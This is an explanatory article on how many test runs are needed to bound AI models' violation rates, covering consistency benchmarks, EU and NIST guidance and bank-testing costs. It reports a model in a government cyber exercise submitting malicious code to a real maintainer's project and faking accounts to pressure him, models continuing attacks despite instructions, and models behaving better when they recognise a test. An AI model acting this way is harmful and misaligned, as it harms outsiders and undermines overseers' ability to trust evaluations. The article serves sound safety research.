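In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that a single run can miss unauthorised actions by a model. In a cybersecurity exercise, it had asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The models had real internet access, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting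 incident* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says that this caused no real-world harm.

Nine in 43 is 21%. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would have had a 79% chance of missing the behaviour. With five runs, the chance of missing it would have been 31%, and the tester would have needed 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

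### Why one safe answer proves little

The argument for repeated testing has four premises:

1. A deployed model gives each request a distribution of possible responses.
2. One run is one draw from that distribution.
3. "The model refuses this request" is a claim about nearly all of the distribution.
4. One draw is compatible with almost any distribution. A model that complies half the time also has an even chance of refusing on the first run.

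One refusal shows, with 95% confidence, only that the model complies in less than 95% of runs, so it doesn't establish that the model reliably refuses. One harmful answer is much more informative because it proves that the model can give harmful answers.

The first premise doesn't hold with greedy decoding and batch-invariant kernels, because the same text then always gets the same response and one run is enough for that text. But changing a single word could still change the response, so the tester would need more inputs instead of more runs.

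Larsen, who measured how often refusals flip, recommends one run per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, or ten if the test mixes temperatures. These run counts are meant to identify a model's most common response, which is easier than ruling out a harmful one. If a model complies with a harmful request in 10% of runs, three runs will miss that behavior 73% of the time, and ten will miss it 35% of the time.

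### What averages can support

One run per prompt is a good design if the tester only wants an average rate over many prompts. The uncertainty of her estimate has two parts:

variance of the estimate = (variance of the rates between prompts ÷ number of prompts) + (average variance within a prompt ÷ total number of runs)

If the total number of runs is fixed, adding prompts instead of repeating them reduces the first part and leaves the second unchanged.

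Suppose 10% of prompts get a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do, so the average rate is 5%. A tester can do 1,000 runs. Her estimate of the average rate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points if she runs 1,000 prompts once each, and 1.6 points if she runs 100 prompts ten times each.

However, the test with 1,000 prompts would find only about half of the 100 risky ones. Its results would also look the same if every prompt had a 5% rate. Ten runs on each of 100 prompts would almost certainly identify every risky prompt in the sample and show that the model is split about evenly on them.

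A developer can therefore support a claim such as "the model gives a harmful answer to 5% of requests like these" by running each prompt once, but not a claim about any particular request. Repeated runs also make sense when new prompts are expensive, such as when an expert has to write them. A sensible compromise is to run many prompts once each, then repeat those where a failure would do the most damage.

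### Replaying one incident

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI repeatedly studied the same situation after the incident. When a long task exceeds the amount of text a model can process, the software sometimes replaces the earlier text with a summary. AISI produced such a summary from the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, and let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the internet responses, so nobody could be harmed.

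They also added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They ran each model 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model. Across ten models, 42% of runs continued the attack.

Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. The 95% interval for that rate is 2.5% to 31%. A tester who ran this test only once would have had an 88% chance of concluding that the instruction worked.

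The original exercise led to unauthorised action in 21% of runs, but almost every replay led to an attack. One likely reason is that the replays began after Mythos 5 had planned the attack, when most of the random choices that could have changed the outcome had already been made. A violation rate for an agent therefore means little unless the tester also reports where in the task the runs began.

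Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the models directly about the situation. Six of seven models frequently attacked in situations where their own answers indicated that attacking would harm a real person. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour. A developer can't replace repeated runs by asking the model what is harmful, especially when the result depends on how the question is worded.

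To find out whether the incident was a one-off, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model might attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code:

| Model | Runs per scenario | Runs with an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5 | 1% |
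| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 0% |

Opus 5.5 had 300 clean runs, three on each of 100 scenarios. If the scenarios were drawn at random from a larger set, its average failure rate over that set is at most 3%, with 95% confidence. The limit would be 1% if each run had used a different scenario, but three runs of one scenario may all be clean for the same reason. For any single scenario, three clean runs only show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below 63%.

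A rate of zero can also have different causes. When Opus 5.5 did not attack, its reasoning was mostly that an attack was harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so its rate might rise where an attack is easier.

### Consistent decisions and free wording

Rabanser and colleagues, who measured the reliability of AI agents, discuss the objection that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless. They reply that developers can leave out any measure that conflicts with a system's purpose.

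Most safety evaluations need only require consistent decisions. A model can refuse a dangerous request in many ways, as long as it refuses. The bank's system can vary the wording of its apology if the remedy stays the same. An agent may take different routes to the same result, unless a rule requires a certain order, such as looking up the transaction before denying a refund.

Consistent decisions can still be bad ones. In the replays, Mythos 5 attacked in 25 of 25 runs and scored a perfect 1 on outcome consistency, where an even split scores 0. When instructed not to attack, it was much safer, attacking in only 3 of 25 runs, but its score fell to 0.58. An alignment evaluation should therefore demand a low violation rate first, and use consistency to find cases that need more runs.

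### How researchers measure consistency now

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as searching the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent handles simulated customer requests, including refunds and cancelled bookings.

Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero if the model allowed it. The researchers also reworded each task five times, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. These were the main results:

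- Outcome consistency was low for all models, so agents that could solve a task often failed to do so every time.
- Agents chose similar types of actions from run to run, but in different orders.
- Most models coped well with faulty tools, but rewording the task still reduced many models' accuracy.
- Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

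Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The most common violation in τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund, an error that would concern a bank.

The study by Rabanser and colleagues has some weaknesses. It used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. It ran each task only five times, which tends to make the scores for outcome consistency too high. Readers also found a mistake in how an earlier version of the paper calculated this measure. Rabanser and colleagues note that they tested only one set of supporting software per benchmark, and that agents might be less consistent at higher temperatures.

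They also answer the objection that capable models will become reliable anyway, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. They agree that a perfectly accurate model is perfectly consistent, but say that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs on average can score anywhere from 0.64 (a 90% chance on every task) to 1 (certain success on 90% of tasks and certain failure on the rest). At an average of 99%, it must score at least 0.96. The objection therefore becomes stronger as accuracy rises, but an agent that succeeds 99% of the time could still fail every time on a few dangerous cases.

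Other researchers have found the same gap between average success and consistency. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies the same framework to a test in which agents reproduce scientific results and notes that two agents with identical average accuracy can differ substantially in consistency. *Claw-Eval* (2026) made online services fail up to 60% of the time. The share of tasks that agents solved in at least one of three runs barely changed, but the share they solved in all three fell sharply. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resilient model, the gap between the two shares grew from 10 to 21 percentage points.

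*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines the causes of inconsistency, including vague instructions. If a request has two reasonable interpretations, two different results may both be acceptable, and the user may need to clarify it. When a setting changes, the study also counts how many tasks enter or leave the group that the agent solves every time. This lets a developer check whether a fix made the agent less reliable on some tasks, even if average success went up.

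The problem extends to easy tasks. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variations (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

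The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and the variations in a family, their average fell to 86%. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Among the leading companies' models that the paper highlights, the lowest score was 18.6%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

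Much of the fall among the best models comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model that is right 97% of the time on each of four questions would get all four right only 89% of the time if its errors were unrelated. The lower figure is still more relevant to someone who relies on every answer. But it doesn't describe easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries.

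### What rules and standards require

Some older industries have strict rules about consistency, while rules for AI are much less specific. Rabanser and colleagues note, for example, that US aviation authorities require flight-critical software to run deterministically.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. This seems mainly to require steady performance over time. A system that was right in 90% of cases every month might comply even if it gave two customers with the same complaint different remedies. The article doesn't specify how many times to run a test.

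The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on managing AI risks. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, summarise a recent NIST draft that divides an evaluation into four stages: set objectives, design tests for the context, apply the measurements and question the evidence. A tester who follows these stages still has to decide how many runs to make. Pan and colleagues add that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact system in use. If the bank changes a prompt, model or tool, it has to retest whatever the change affects.

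US banks have even less guidance, because the model risk guidance that federal banking agencies issued in April 2026 excludes generative AI and AI agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a standard document to help fill the gap. Hsu is a former acting head of a US banking regulator.

In the document, a bank would state that an agent works reliably under four conditions: how independently it acts, where it operates, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. Failing a minimum safety requirement would prevent the bank from issuing the profile, however good the agent's average performance was. There are three levels of evidence:

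| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Asserted | The bank compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent |
| Validated | The bank tests the agent in its own environment |
| Verified | An independent assessor runs the same tests |

Hsu and colleagues say that agents need repeated tests because they can respond differently to the same task, and that more runs may be necessary if results vary or mistakes have serious consequences. They leave the number of runs to each test plan. With a validated profile, the bank may claim that no critical control failed "under the conditions we tested". That claim would be true even if the bank had run each scenario only once, so a regulator should check the number of runs before relying on it.

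### Five guarantees and their costs

A regulator or customer could demand any of five guarantees. In the table, a violation is a reply that reveals another customer's data, and the confidence level is 95%.

| Guarantee | Example | Randomness covered | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-case violation bound | On this complaint, fewer than 1 run in 1,000 is a violation | Sampling and server | Repeated requests, a judge | 2,995 clean runs |
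| Stability across wordings | The same limit holds for each of 36 listed wordings | Sampling and server, for every listed wording | As above, plus an agreed list of wordings | 107,820 clean runs |
| All-runs success | The agent completes 90% of tasks in all of eight runs | Sampling, server, tools and choice of task | Repeated runs, tasks with checkable results | 2,400 runs for 300 tasks, with a margin of 3.4 points |
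| Population bound | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies to complaints like these are violations | Sampling, server and choice of complaint | A random sample of complaints, a judge | 2,995 clean runs, each on a new complaint |
| Full decision distribution | No action 44.5%, corrected record 30%, payment 25.5% | Sampling and server | Repeated requests, or token probabilities | About 1,050 runs for a margin of 3 points, or one forward pass if the reply starts with a remedy code |

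The per-case bound and the population bound take the same number of runs to verify, but a system can meet the population bound even if it reveals data every time it gets one very rare complaint. Checking the per-case bound would reveal this only if someone thought to test that complaint. The full distribution is the most useful guarantee for the customer with the overdraft fee, because it shows how likely she was to get a different remedy. But with a margin of three percentage points, it couldn't show whether a violation happens once in 1,000 runs.

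The amount of testing needed rises quickly if a guarantee has to cover many cases separately. If a regulator names 500 complaints and wants the violation rate to be below 1 in 1,000 for each one, the bank has two options.

An evaluator could certify each of the 500 complaints separately and publish a list of those that passed. If it accepted a 5% risk of error on each test, up to 25 unsafe complaints could be expected to pass. To be 95% confident that the list contains no unsafe complaints, it would have to divide the 5% by 500, leaving a 0.01% risk per complaint. Each complaint would then need ln(0.0001) ÷ ln(0.999), or 9,206, clean runs, for a total of 4.6 million runs.

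Alternatively, the bank could make a single claim about all the complaints and withdraw it if any run is a violation. Then 2,995 runs per complaint are enough, or 1.5 million in total. The claim can be wrong only if an unsafe complaint gets 2,995 clean runs, which has a probability of at most 5%, however many other complaints the bank tests. The table's figure for 36 wordings uses this approach.

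The all-or-nothing claim takes fewer runs to test but is much harder to pass. Suppose the true violation rate is 1 in 100,000 on every complaint, 100 times better than the regulator requires. The bank would still expect about 15 violations in 1.5 million runs and would almost certainly have to withdraw the claim. With separate certificates, about 456 of the 500 complaints would pass.

At one cent per run, the all-or-nothing test would cost $15,000 and the separate certificates $46,000. A bank might accept that for a system handling thousands of complaints. But an agent can take hundreds of steps on one task. If each run cost $10, testing a single scenario would cost about $30,000, and separate certificates for 500 scenarios would cost $46 million.

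### Matching the demand to the stakes

Few systems need the strictest guarantee. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant if someone checks its work but unacceptable if nobody does.

This assumes that the person really checks. Hsu and colleagues warn that staff who approve everything automatically give the agent more autonomy than the bank intended. They suggest measuring how long staff take to approve proposals and how often they change or reject them. The bank can also insert deliberately wrong proposals, which it blocks before they take effect, to see whether staff notice them. A bank that wants to make fewer runs because a human reviews the proposals should have this kind of evidence.

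The acceptable violation rate depends on how much harm a violation does and how many requests the system handles. Suppose the bank answers 100,000 complaints a year and can accept rude replies to 1% of them but at most one reply a year that reveals another customer's data. A population bound of 1% takes 299 clean runs, while a bound of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

Testing alone cannot practically verify very strict limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To show a violation rate below one in a billion, a tester would need about three billion runs without a violation.

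Controls outside the model can make such targets more realistic. Suppose the bank adds a filter that checks every reply for other customers' data. With 2,995 clean runs, the bank can show that the model reveals such data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies. If the filter catches all 299 test leaks, the bank can show that the filter misses fewer than 1 in 100. Together, these limits imply with at least 90% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 replies reveal such data. This takes about 3,300 tests instead of 300,000.

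The calculation works only if the filter catches the model's real leaks as reliably as it catches the test leaks. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents based on the same model tend to fail together, in which case multiplying their failure rates underestimates how often they all fail. A filter that uses the same language model might miss exactly the leaks that the model produces. A simple program that searches for account numbers would be less likely to miss those leaks. Better still, the bank could block the model's access to other customers' accounts while it answers a complaint.

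AISI drew a similar lesson from its incident. Järviniemi and colleagues say test environments must prevent harm even if a model tries to cause it, and AISI no longer relies on the model to stay within the exercise.

### When the model recognises the test

Every guarantee based on test runs assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. If it behaves better when it detects a test, the runs come from the wrong distribution, and adding more runs doesn't correct this.

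Suppose a model never breaks a rule when it recognises a test, but breaks it in 10% of other runs. If it recognises the test in 90% of runs, the tester will measure a violation rate of 1%. In real use, the rate would be 10% if the model never mistook its work for a test. A million test runs would make the 1% estimate very precise, but it would still be far below the rate in real use.

Järviniemi and colleagues found signs of this problem. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often but suspected a test much more often, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment rather than from recognising the test.

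A model's written reasoning may also understate its suspicions. When the researchers later asked Mythos 5 about the purpose of the exercise, 45% of its answers said it was at least partly an alignment test. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true level of suspicion during the task could lie between the two figures.

Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs and tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might have been more careful if it had treated the targets as real. But Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated during the original incident, when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model describes its situation as a simulation.

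A clean run in which the model suspected a test shouldn't count towards a bound on its violation rate. Suppose a tester records 2,995 clean runs, and in 90% of them the model writes that it is probably being tested. The remaining 300 or so runs support a limit of 1%, not the 0.1% that all 2,995 would support. Even 1% may be too optimistic, because the model could have recognised the test without writing that it had. A developer who publishes a violation bound should therefore also publish the number of clean runs in which the model showed no sign of recognising the test.

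The bank can avoid the problem by checking real decisions. If staff read 2,995 randomly chosen replies to customers and find no violations, they can state the same population bound as before, and the model had no test to recognise. But any violation they find has already reached a customer. For severe violations, the bank would still need tests before release and controls that work even if those tests were misleading.
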